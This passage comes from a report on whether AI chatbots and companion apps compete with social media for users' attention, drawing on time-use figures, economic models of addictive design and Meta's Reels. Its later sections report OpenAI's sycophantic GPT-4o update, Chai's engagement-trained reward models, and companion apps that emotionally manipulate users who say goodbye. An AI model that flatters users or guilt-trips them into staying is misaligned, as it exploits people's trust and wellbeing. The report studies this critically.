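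Abstaining had no significant effect on how happy or anxious people felt, but this experiment could easily have missed an improvement as small as the 0.06 standard deviations found in the much larger Facebook deactivation study. The result therefore does not show that assistants are more benign than Facebook.

The study did not measure social media use as an outcome. The fourteen-day group may have spent some of their former ChatGPT time scrolling, which would make assistants and feeds substitutes, or they may have scrolled less because they were busier, which would make the two complements. The results are compatible with either.

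### How many hours people spend with companions

According to DatingNews, the analytics firm Sensor Tower found that Americans spent about 580 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 705 million in early 2026. Time on dating apps and apps for meeting people fell from 330 million to 280 million hours.

Another published version of the figure for early 2026 is 6.7 billion hours, almost ten times as much. The lower figure, 705 million, is probably right. Most people don't use companion apps. In Sensor Tower's own survey, only 12% of people aged 18 to 24 had used one in the previous three months. Even if 10% of all 340 million or so Americans did, the lower figure would mean 14 minutes a day for each user over three months, which is believable, while the higher one would mean more than two hours.

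The higher figure also fits badly with Sensor Tower's global projection for all generative AI apps, which comes to about 18 billion hours a quarter. If it were right, Americans' use of companion apps alone would make up more than a third of that total, which includes ChatGPT, an app that reached a billion monthly users in May. Finally, *Los estadounidenses pasan más del doble de tiempo con asistentes virtuales* (Grupo de Diarios América, 2026) reports in its headline that Americans spend more than twice as long with AI as on dating apps. That matches 705 million hours with AI and 280 million on dating apps, whereas 6.7 billion hours would be 24 times as long.

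DatingNews also reports that time on companion apps more than doubled, but its own figures show growth of 22%. Sensor Tower's announcement reports that doubling for all generative AI apps, so DatingNews probably confused the two categories.

Most of the growth in companion app use cannot have come from dating apps. Companion apps gained 125 million hours while dating and social discovery apps lost 50 million, so even if every lost hour had moved to companion apps, that would account for only 40% of the gain. Only about a third of the young adults who had used a companion app said they wanted real companionship from it. Many of the others may have been using it as entertainment, which would make games and video more likely sources of the time.

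App figures miss people who use a general-purpose assistant for company. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of American adults that May, 31% of those asked said they considered their chatbot a friend, and 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. Surveys of teenagers give higher figures for use, partly because they count it more broadly. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, counting general-purpose assistants used as companions. Among those users, 80% said they still spent more time with friends than with AI. This suggests that companions have not taken over most of these teenagers' social lives, though they could still take an hour a week from them.

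### Trials of chatbots and human contact

Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so a survey that finds more loneliness among users cannot show whether chatbots caused it. Trials that assign people to talk to one can provide better evidence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether they discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. People who used it more ended up lonelier and socialized less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this central finding has the same weakness as a survey. People who were having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more.

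Short trials of companions have had more positive results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. For a lonely person with 15 spare minutes, a companion may therefore be a better choice than a feed. But the comparison held time fixed, so it does not show whether people with a companion on their phones would watch less YouTube or see less of their friends.

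The evidence on longer-term use is less favourable. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by several members of the same team, *Living with AI Companions*, which found that sustained use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. They also cite *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying over Time*, by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), whose title describes another way a chatbot could reduce human contact. If a chatbot that always agrees makes friends seem like hard work, people may see them less even when they have time. A companion could then relieve loneliness for an evening but increase it over a year. The two-week abstention experiment cannot settle whether this happens, because most of its participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

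None of these studies measures how much time moves between companions and feeds. A direct test would repeat the Facebook and Instagram payment experiment with companion app users. National totals don't help much yet, because the 125 million hours that companion apps gained in the United States come to only about 15 seconds a day per American.

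## Economic models of how rivalry shapes design

When a company can gain users' time only at a rival's expense, competition may push it to make a better product, or to make one that is harder to stop using. Economists and computer scientists have built models that produce each outcome. Which one occurs depends largely on how scarce attention is, and on whether users can tell a good service from a bad one and choose accordingly.

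### How competition can make services worse

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model platforms that are free to use and earn more the longer people stay. Each platform first chooses its addictiveness, d. A user sees these choices, joins as many platforms as she likes and divides her time among them. Her payoff is

payoff = Σ u(aₖ, dₖ) − C(Σ aₖ)

where aₖ is the time she spends on platform k, u is the benefit she gets there, and C is the cost of her total time, meaning whatever else she could have done with it. Her total time cannot exceed a limit, A.

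When a platform is more addictive, a user benefits less from any given amount of time on it but more from one more minute. She therefore prefers to join less addictive platforms, but spends more time on the more addictive ones once she has joined. Infinite scrolling and loot boxes, the randomized prizes in some video games, might work this way. Habit is one possible mechanism, because after a period of heavy use, people need more time on a service to enjoy it as much as before.

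With a second platform, users can refuse to join a bad service and still have another, which encourages both platforms to stay attractive. But each platform also gains an incentive to become more addictive, because it can now take users' time from its rival.

The functions behind one of the economists' graphs make it possible to work out which effect wins. With time in hours, they are

u(a, d) = 1 − e^(−(a − d)) and C = 0.5 × total time

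Addictiveness here acts like dead time. If d is 0.05 hours, the user's benefit reaches zero only after three minutes on a platform.

Suppose she has 30 minutes a day and there is one platform. If it is not addictive, she would like to spend about 42 minutes (ln 2 hours) on it, after which more time would lower her payoff, so she uses all 30 minutes she has. Addictive features couldn't increase her time on it, so the platform has none, and her payoff is 1 − e^(−0.5) − 0.25 = 0.143.

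Now an identical platform arrives. If neither is addictive, she spends 15 minutes on each and her payoff rises to 0.192, because the first minutes on any platform are the most rewarding. But this can't last. She divides her time so that another minute would be worth the same on either platform, which gives

time on platform 1 = A/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

If platform 1 adds three minutes of addictiveness, it gets 16.5 minutes and platform 2 gets 13.5. Platform 2 has the same incentive. Both keep raising d until the user would do just as well to drop one of them and spend all 30 minutes on the other:

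2 × (1 − e^(−(0.25 − d))) = 1 − e^(−(0.5 − d))

(The cost of her time is the same on both sides, so it cancels.) The solution is d = 0.05 hours, or three minutes. Each platform again gets 15 minutes of her time, and her payoff is 0.112. Neither platform gains from its addictive features, but neither would gain by being the only one to drop them. The user is more than a fifth worse off than with a single platform.

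The result reverses if the user has an hour. A single platform without addictive features would get only 42 minutes of it, so it makes itself addictive enough to fill the rest. This leaves her no better off than if she had never joined. With two platforms, a platform that did this would lose her to the other.

| Time available | Platforms | Addictiveness | Time on each | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
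| 30 minutes | One | 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.143 |
| 30 minutes | Two | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.112 |
| 60 minutes | One | 18 minutes | 60 minutes | 0 |
| 60 minutes | Two | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.072 |
| 120 minutes | One | 18 minutes | 60 minutes | 0 |
| 120 minutes | Two | 18 minutes | 60 minutes | 0 |

In this example, the second platform harms the user if she has less than about 49 minutes, helps her if she has between 49 minutes and two hours, and has no effect on her if she has more. Ichihashi and Kim prove that, for a wide class of benefit and cost functions, competition harms users when attention is very scarce and cannot harm them when it is plentiful. Between those extremes, whether competition harms users depends on the functions.

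Addictive features cost nothing in this version of the model. If they were instead expensive enough to develop, competing platforms would choose more of them than a single owner of all the platforms would, however much time users have. The single owner would not pay for features that mainly shift users' time from one of its services to another.

### Minutes from rivals and minutes from sleep

A fixed pool of attention does not by itself make rivalry harmful. In the 60-minute case, the user spends exactly an hour in total whether there is one platform or two, and she is still better off with two. To tell whether competition hurts, we also need to know whether people would fill the same time with services that had no addictive features. A user with 30 minutes to spend would, so addictive features can only move her minutes from one platform to the other.

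The size of the pool also determines where a platform's gains come from. In the 30-minute case, three extra minutes of addictiveness gained a platform 1.5 minutes, all from its rival. If the user has two hours and the platforms are not yet at their most addictive, the same change gains the full three minutes. Those minutes come from sleep, friends or whatever else she would have been doing, not from the rival.

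A platform has a stronger reason to be addictive when the pool of attention can expand. If the pool is fixed, the platforms' efforts cancel out and the user is left with a lower-quality product. When the pool can expand, each platform keeps the attention it gains, and the user loses time as well as quality. Merging the two platforms would remove the incentive to be addictive only if the pool is fixed.

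Real feeds probably have both incentives. In Goodman and colleagues' payment experiment, about a third of the lost Facebook time and nearly half of the lost Instagram time went to other social apps, YouTube and games. If a feed gains time from roughly the same places it loses time to, a more gripping Facebook would take some of its extra minutes from rivals and more from elsewhere. Some models exclude gains from elsewhere by assumption. For example, *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets* (Zhu, Cheung and Xie, 2025) assumes that total attention is bounded and studies how creators divide it.

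### When more use means less benefit

The platforms in Ichihashi and Kim's model sacrifice quality on purpose. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform that aims only to make its users happy can do similar damage, because it sees what people do and has to guess what they want. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips without knowing whether the guests loved the chips or were hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

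In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and goes through a feed one item at a time. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, an item appeals to the impulsive side and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. For every item viewed, the user also gives up W, the value of doing something else.

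A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is getting something out of the feed. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive side keeps scrolling. Adding the two phases together gives

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness makes the visit longer and the benefit smaller. The reflective side foresees this and stays away altogether if the expected benefit is negative.

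Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average. With no moreishness (p = 0), she views ten and gets a benefit of 5. At p = 0.8, she views 14 and gets a benefit of 1. At p = 5/6, she views 15 and gets no benefit, and at any higher p she quits. A platform that tested increasingly moreish content would see engagement rise by half and then drop to zero.

But suppose the platform had improved its content in another way, so that the user wanted 15 items instead of ten. She would view 15 and get a benefit of 7.5. The average visit is equally long in both cases, so a platform that measures only visit length can't tell them apart.

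Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement gives users close to the highest possible benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. They also identify a failure that involves no impulsiveness, in which content holds people because it takes longer to give them what they came for. An example is a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over five replies could fail its users in the same way.

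In the model, some moreishness can leave the user better off if the content that appeals to impulse is also more enjoyable on reflection, but a platform that maximizes engagement will still make its content too moreish. Surveys can help the platform detect this. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

### Users who can judge and leave

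This model has only one platform, but a better rival would raise W, the value of doing something else. If W rises from 1 to 1.2 in the example, the user quits once the average visit exceeds 12.5 items instead of 15. A good alternative therefore limits how moreish a feed can become, but only through the decision to visit, because W does not affect the user's impulsive side once scrolling has started.

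The usual argument for competition is that a company that treats its users badly loses them. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) tests this argument for recommender systems that learn from their users. In the model, two platforms that each want as many users as possible commit to learning algorithms, and each user then picks one platform and stays with it. The algorithms have to try options of unknown quality before they can recommend the best ones.

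With a single user, competition gives that user the best service that any available algorithm can provide. With many users, competition guarantees less. Suppose the best possible recommendations are worth 5 to a user if the system learns only from that person, and 9 if it learns from everybody (these numbers are invented). Any outcome from 5 to 9 can then be stable. A platform that offers 6 can keep all its users even if its rival has a better algorithm, because the rival has no data from other users and the first person to switch would get at most 5.

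Forcing the platforms to share data doesn't fully solve this. When a system tries out unfamiliar options, the users who receive them tend to get worse results, while everybody benefits from what the system learns. Each user would therefore rather go to a platform that experiments less and learns from the other platform's users. As a result, both platforms experiment too little, and in some of the cases Jagadeesan and colleagues study, every symmetric equilibrium falls short of the best outcome.

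Users who want to leave a platform also need a rival to switch to. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*, a 2025 model of services that depend on advertising, finds that strategic use of advertising can help tip a market towards a single winner, which leaves users without that option.

Judging a service is a separate problem. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, consider a user whose software agent asks several platforms for a recommendation and picks one. The platforms can't change how good their items are, but they can exaggerate:

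claimed value = true value + λ × (1 − true value)

All values lie between 0 and 1, and λ runs from 0 for an honest platform to 1 for one that claims every item is perfect. If the agent keeps no record of past claims, there is an equilibrium in which every platform sets λ to 1. The claims are then useless, so the agent chooses at random and the user gets an average item.

The agent can do better if it records how much each platform has overstated and subtracts that from later claims. But it learns only about the items the user actually tries, and each extra platform needs its own record. The user is certain to do at least as well on average as with her original platform if

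number of choices ≥ n × Ψ ÷ (G − δ/(2ν))

Here n is the number of platforms, Ψ is the cost of checking one of them, and G is what the user would gain if all the claims were accurate. The parameter δ measures how much a platform's overstatement varies, and ν measures how random the agent's choices are. The formula applies only when G is larger than δ/(2ν).

With the researchers' default settings, Ψ is about 13. If 16 platforms each overstate by a constant amount and G is 0.1, the guarantee requires about 2,100 choices, or 14 months at five a day. That is a worst case, and gains can come much sooner. In one simulation, users were ahead after 128 choices, although the formula required 1,465.

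The researchers also simulated 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate. After 4,096 choices, users were an average of 0.048 better off than with their original platform, but about a third were still worse off. When Zheng and colleagues based the items on real Amazon products, the average user did not clearly gain. The platforms' products were more alike, so the benefit of access to all of them was smaller than the loss from randomness in the agent's choices.

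These results support competition under fairly demanding conditions. The agent has to learn the true value of whatever the user tried, which Kleinberg and colleagues say a platform can't observe. An agent that judged a feed by how long its user stayed would repeat the platform's mistake of treating time spent as value.

### Advertising and subscriptions

Ichihashi and Kim also consider platforms that charge a fixed price. These platforms earn nothing from extra time, so they choose no addictive features, but users don't necessarily benefit. In the 30-minute example, a single paid platform charges the user's whole benefit and leaves her with zero, compared with 0.143 from a single free one. Two paid platforms charge 0.049 each and leave her with 0.095, less than the 0.112 she gets from two free, addictive ones.

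The last comparison follows from what the user could do instead. If she dropped one of the addictive platforms, she could spend the time on the other, where extra minutes are worth more to her. That makes it easier to leave, so each platform has to make her better off to keep her. Ichihashi and Kim prove that with at least two platforms and a fixed pool of time, users always do better with the free services. A less addictive service is therefore not necessarily better for the user, although free services in practice include ads, which the model does not treat as a drawback.

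Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, do count them and reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, some users overestimate how informative ads are and buy too much of the advertised products. Their extra demand raises the price for everyone else, so both groups do worse than under a subscription. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), competition between platforms does not remove the problem, because ads soften that competition. The harm here comes from what people buy, whereas in Ichihashi and Kim's model it comes from the design of the service, so both results can be right.

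Neither model includes the cost of providing each minute, which matters for chatbots. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses a chatbot for five hours a month, and each minute costs the company one cent. The company earns $17 a month from that subscriber. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average one stays ten months and earns the company $170.

Suppose a design change adds an hour of use a month. The monthly profit falls to $16.40, and if nobody stays longer, the subscriber's value falls to $164. But if the monthly cancellation rate drops to 9%, the average subscriber stays for 11.1 months and is worth $182. The extra hour covers its cost if it cuts the cancellation rate to just under 9.7%. These figures are invented, but they show how a small effect on retention can outweigh the cost of computing.

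Two 2026 models look specifically at ads in AI services. In *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), ads make a chatbot's answers worse but also bring in money that can pay for better ones. If the damage is mild and ads are lucrative enough, a broad range of users can be better off than under a pure subscription. If the damage is severe, users who value quality most can be worse off, even when everyone gets the best version.

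*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) allows for users who stop coming back and for free users who later subscribe. It finds that when deciding whether to show an ad, the option that is better for revenue is also better for welfare, except when the two options earn similar amounts. This result is reassuring about individual ads, but it covers only advertising decisions, so it can't rule out other ways of holding on to users.

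### Agents that choose among platforms

A personal agent could change what platforms compete for. If the agent compares the options and brings back one answer, a platform gains little from a gripping home page and a lot from ranking high with the agent. Some shopping services already work partly like this. Amazon's Buy for Me, for example, completes purchases from outside merchants at the customer's request.

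Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated a shopping market with language models acting as users, agents and platforms. They built shopping requests from real Amazon histories, held back one product that each customer had bought and rated highly, and tested whether the simulated customer would end up with it. That product was among the candidates about 20% of the time when the customer first had to pick one of six platforms, and nearly 90% of the time when an agent asked all six.

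Most of that improvement follows from the set-up. The researchers put each product on one platform and gave it only a 10% chance of appearing on each of the others, and their formula predicts 20% and 87% without any language model. The change from six platforms to 24 is more informative. The right product became 8 percentage points more likely to be a candidate but 13 points less likely to be the one the customer bought, because more products were competing for places on the agent's three-item shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist from one item to six barely helped, since most of the added places were near the bottom.

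Attention remained scarce, but platforms now competed for the top of an agent's list rather than for people's time. This competition is more strictly zero-sum, because people can spend more time on feeds by cutting back on sleep or television, while a ranking has only one first place, which a platform can take only by displacing another.

Platforms can also compete badly in a new way, by describing their products in confident, one-sided language. In the simulation, the third of platforms that did this won 73% to 78% of first places. When the agent could check each platform's earlier claims against customers' reviews, that share fell to between 36% and 41%, close to their share of the market. Purchases of the right product rose by about 6 points.

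Even an accurate agent can leave people worse off if those people make the final choice themselves. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, assume that shoppers give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. In an invented example, a woman is choosing between two blenders. The better one is worth $10 a month to her and costs $6, and the other is worth $2 and costs $1.50. The difference in quality stands out, so she buys the better one and gains $4.

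An assistant then finds a third blender, worth $7.50 and priced at $3.70, and the price of the best one drops to $5.50. The assistant correctly ranks the best blender first and the new one second. Side by side, the two are similar in quality but far apart in price, so price stands out and the shopper buys the cheaper one. She gains $3.80, less than before, even though the blender she used to buy is still on the list and costs less than it did.

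An agent that makes the choice for her avoids this mistake, but because it gives quality its full weight, the makers of better products may be able to charge more. Who controls the agent also matters. In Guo and colleagues' model, the shopping platform offers either an assistant or an agent, depending on which earns it more commission. The design it prefers can leave customers worse off than having no AI.

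Sellers will adapt to AI assistants. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which half the customers had an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra. The assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day while sellers' behaviour stayed the same, and $8.70 once sellers adapted, mainly by raising basic rates. Customers without assistants paid about the same as before. However, the simulated customers read the fine print on 82.5% of days, while at most 1% of real shoppers did in field studies, so the dollar amounts may not carry over to real markets.

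These studies cover purchases, where the customer wants the product and not the search. Entertainment is different because an agent can pick a video but can't watch it for somebody. An ad-funded video platform would still profit from longer viewing after an agent chose the video. Companionship from an AI is even harder to delegate, since the conversation is the product.

### What each result assumes

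| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Rivalry can make platforms more addictive (Ichihashi and Kim) | Time is scarce. Users can join several platforms and know how addictive each one is. Features that hold attention also lower quality. |
| Free platforms can be better for users than paid ones (Ichihashi and Kim) | There are at least two platforms and a fixed total of time. Ads do no harm. |
| More use can mean less benefit (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Impulse can keep a visit going. Users can predict what a visit is worth on average. |
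| Competition guarantees a minimum but not the best service (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | Users choose one platform and stay. Platforms want users, not minutes. |
| Access to more platforms benefits users (Zheng and colleagues) | Users make enough choices. The agent learns the true value of what they try, and each platform exaggerates fairly consistently. |
| Advertising leaves users worse off (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Some users trust ads too much. |
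| An accurate shopping assistant can do harm (Guo and colleagues) | The assistant knows what shoppers want, but they overweight whatever stands out. Each seller charges everybody the same price. |

The number of platforms a person uses matters especially. If users in Ichihashi and Kim's model could join only one, rival platforms would compete until none of them was addictive. Most people can easily use several feeds, so harmful competition is more plausible there. An assistant that remembers its user's job and family is harder to replace or to use alongside a rival. Competition for new customers could then favour a good product, while existing ones would have the weak protection that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe.

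Ichihashi and Kim's main result also assumes that a platform with no competitors won't make its service addictive if doing so gains it nothing. If it instead made the service as addictive as users would tolerate, adding a second platform could never hurt users. Ichihashi and Kim show that their result holds without this assumption if addictive features cost even a little to build, which is realistic.

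Ichihashi and Kim assume that features that hold people's attention make a service worse, which may not always be true. Some features, such as a better search tool or a chatbot's memory, may hold people's attention because they are useful. When Ichihashi and Kim instead model features that users both enjoy and spend more time on, competition improves quality however scarce attention is.

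## How companies have responded to rivals for attention

Meta's response to TikTok is the best-documented case of a company rebuilding its products because a rival was taking its users' time. There is less evidence about chatbot makers, and much of what they have done to hold attention would have made sense even without rivals.

### Reels

An internal TikTok document described Reels, Meta's short videos, as a "competitive response" meant especially to win back time from young adults. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Meta spent around $4 billion on Reels in 2024, about 2.5% of its advertising revenue, and was on track to spend $4.5 billion in 2025. The company had to redesign its video player, build tools for creators, and train and run a large AI model to select the videos.

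Meta also gave up some revenue in the shift to Reels, because it shows fewer ads there than elsewhere in its apps. TikTok estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6% of its ad revenue in 2022. A rival's estimate deserves some caution, but the court found that Meta also understood the shift was costing it money in the short term.

Meta measured the effect of Reels with a holdout experiment, giving the feature to most Instagram users and withholding it from a control group. People with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he could think of nothing else that had come close to increasing time spent by that much. A similar test on Facebook had similar results.

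The holdout does not show where the extra time came from. Suppose someone would spend 30 minutes a day on Instagram without Reels and therefore spends about 44 with them. If the extra 14 minutes came from other activities in the same proportions as people reallocated their Instagram time in the payment experiment, TikTok would lose 1.5 minutes, Facebook nearly two, and activities away from the phone about four. TikTok's real loss was probably larger, because Reels resemble TikTok so closely. Still, Reels, which Meta built to compete with TikTok, may have taken more time from sleep, television and time with other people than from TikTok.

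### Whether users got what they wanted

The court concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted. It relied partly on a Facebook experiment with posts from friends, which people say in surveys they would like to see more of. Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time on Facebook was virtually unchanged in both groups. The court also accepted Meta's explanation that feeds contain fewer posts from friends mainly because people now post less in public.

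But time spent does not measure benefit. A photograph of a friend's new baby takes a few seconds to look at, so it could make a visit much better without making it longer, and the test would not have detected the improvement. The change was also small. Fewer than 15% of the posts in Facebook's main feed are now original posts from friends, so a 20% increase adds fewer than three posts in every hundred. The test is good evidence that a few more posts from friends would not increase the time users spend, but it is weak evidence about whether users would be better off with them.

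The Reels result is stronger evidence that users benefited. Since time rose by 48% and openings by more than 10%, the average visit grew by up to about a third (1.48 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.35). In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people decide on reflection whether to visit a feed, and impulse affects only how long they stay. If that is right, the extra visits and the lower quitting rate suggest that people valued Reels. Most of the added time came from longer visits, which could reflect enjoyment, impulse or both. Real people also open apps out of habit, so the extra visits don't prove that they valued Reels.

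Meta also regularly surveys users on whether they are satisfied with Facebook and Instagram and whether they think the apps care about users and are good for the world. The scores had fallen over the years, and the FTC argued that the apps must have got worse. The court gave the surveys little weight because the scores seemed to follow the news. They rose when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that he would give away much of his wealth, and they varied between countries where the apps were identical.

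Those are good reasons to doubt that the surveys measure quality. The court also relied, less persuasively, on a Meta study that found no consistent effects of sentiment on how often people posted, commented or liked things. That would be a serious flaw in a survey meant to predict engagement, but if people regret some of the time they spend on an app, a survey that measured their regret would not predict their engagement well either. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

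### What a monopolist would also have done

Even a company with no rivals would want a feature that raised time spent by 48%, since it could show more ads even if the extra minutes came from sleep. Competition from TikTok explains when Meta built Reels and why it accepted a loss of ad revenue to promote them. A company that owned both Instagram and TikTok would have had much less reason to spend billions making one resemble the other.

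The companies copied each other. TikTok encourages people to import their friend lists from Facebook and Instagram and lets them exchange messages. YouTube added its own short videos, Shorts. We would expect this from the case in Ichihashi and Kim's model where both platforms adopt a feature that holds attention and neither ends up with more time. The model also predicts that users are worse off, but only if the feature makes the service worse, and we can't tell from the holdout experiment whether Reels did.

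Competition may have helped users by limiting ads. The FTC argued that Meta could load friends' posts with ads because it had a monopoly there, but had to show fewer beside Reels because short videos faced competition. The court instead attributed the rise in ads over the years to their improving quality. According to Meta's documents, the company adds ads only when their quality is improving, and the rate at which people buy something after seeing an ad has gone up. Users may not be worse off with more ads if each one bothers them less. The court conceded, however, that Meta's apps could have improved over the years and still be worse than they would be with more competition.

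Meta also shows more ads to people it expects to tolerate them. The court pointed out that companies with plenty of competitors similarly charge customers different prices, as cinemas do with student discounts, so this practice is not a sign of monopoly.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The update made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in detail how this happened.

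OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

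An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for a response is

reward = main score + w × thumbs score

where w is the weight on user feedback. A candid response gets a main score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.3, the candid response wins by 0.95 to 0.87. If w is 0.6, the flattering one wins by 1.14 to 1.10. The balance tips once the weight on users' feedback passes 0.5.

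OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on that impression alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

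OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is sensible but harder to do, because a thumbs-up arrives within seconds, while long-term satisfaction may take months to observe.

The episode is weak evidence that AI companies compete for users' time. Neither statement mentions rivals or describes a reward for longer conversations. The new signal measured approval, although OpenAI does look at usage patterns when it tests a model on a small group of users. A company with no competitors could have made the same mistake, since people's ratings are easy to collect and usually informative. Competition might have made OpenAI more reluctant to delay the update, but nothing in its account suggests this.

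### Chai's tests of longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI friends and fictional characters, had already trained a system explicitly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The company started with GPT-J, a small language model even by the standards of the time, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. The model wrote four possible replies to each user message. A second model, called a reward model, scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring reply.

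Chai trained the reward model on records of earlier conversations, so nobody had to rate them by hand. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user continued the conversation. In another, it counted as good if the user did not press the button for a different reply. A third version required both. Chai tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

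| What counted as a good reply | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continued | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user did not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version trained for longer conversations produced them, but the version that avoided unwanted replies improved retention twice as much while barely lengthening conversations. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the exact size of that difference is uncertain. The paper's summary obscures the weak link between conversation length and retention by saying that conversations up to 70% longer translated into more than 30% better retention. The version with the 30% gain had lengthened conversations by only 17%.

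Chai, which openly set out to make its chatbot engrossing, also passed up a chance to lengthen conversations further. Choosing among 16 replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but writing more replies takes more computing power and can slow the chatbot down, and adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. The company kept the number at four as a compromise.

These results are dated. Today's models are far more capable, and an improvement in GPT-J's replies may have mattered more than the same change would now. Companies also have reason to keep users even when they have no rivals. Irvine and colleagues call retention the overall measure that commercial services often try to improve, and a monopolist that sold ads or subscriptions would want to improve it too.

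### When people say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, so the software can detect when it is about to lose their attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four rounds of messages with a companion and announce that it was leaving. They did this 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

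| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Ads in the app |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average was 37% across the first five apps, or 31% with Flourish included. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions claimed they would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically stopping the user from leaving.

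Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had neither ads nor paid extras at the time. It produced none of these replies, which suggests that a company can avoid them if it wants to. Advertising alone does not explain the differences among the other five apps, because Chai had ads but the lowest rate.

It is also unclear how many of these replies the companies intended. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulation after only four exchanges must be part of an app's default behaviour. But users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model playing a possessive boyfriend may produce a clingy goodbye without any instruction from the company. The company is still responsible for leaving such replies in place, but the audit cannot show whether they were a deliberate tactic or role-play that the company tolerated.

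To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send it a farewell. The software replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. After the neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 more seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the reply said the companion had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The averages for the other four messages ranged from 42 to 63 seconds.

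Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Some people replied to the other tactics in anger, and enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. After being "grabbed" by the arm, one participant offered to return after eight in the evening.

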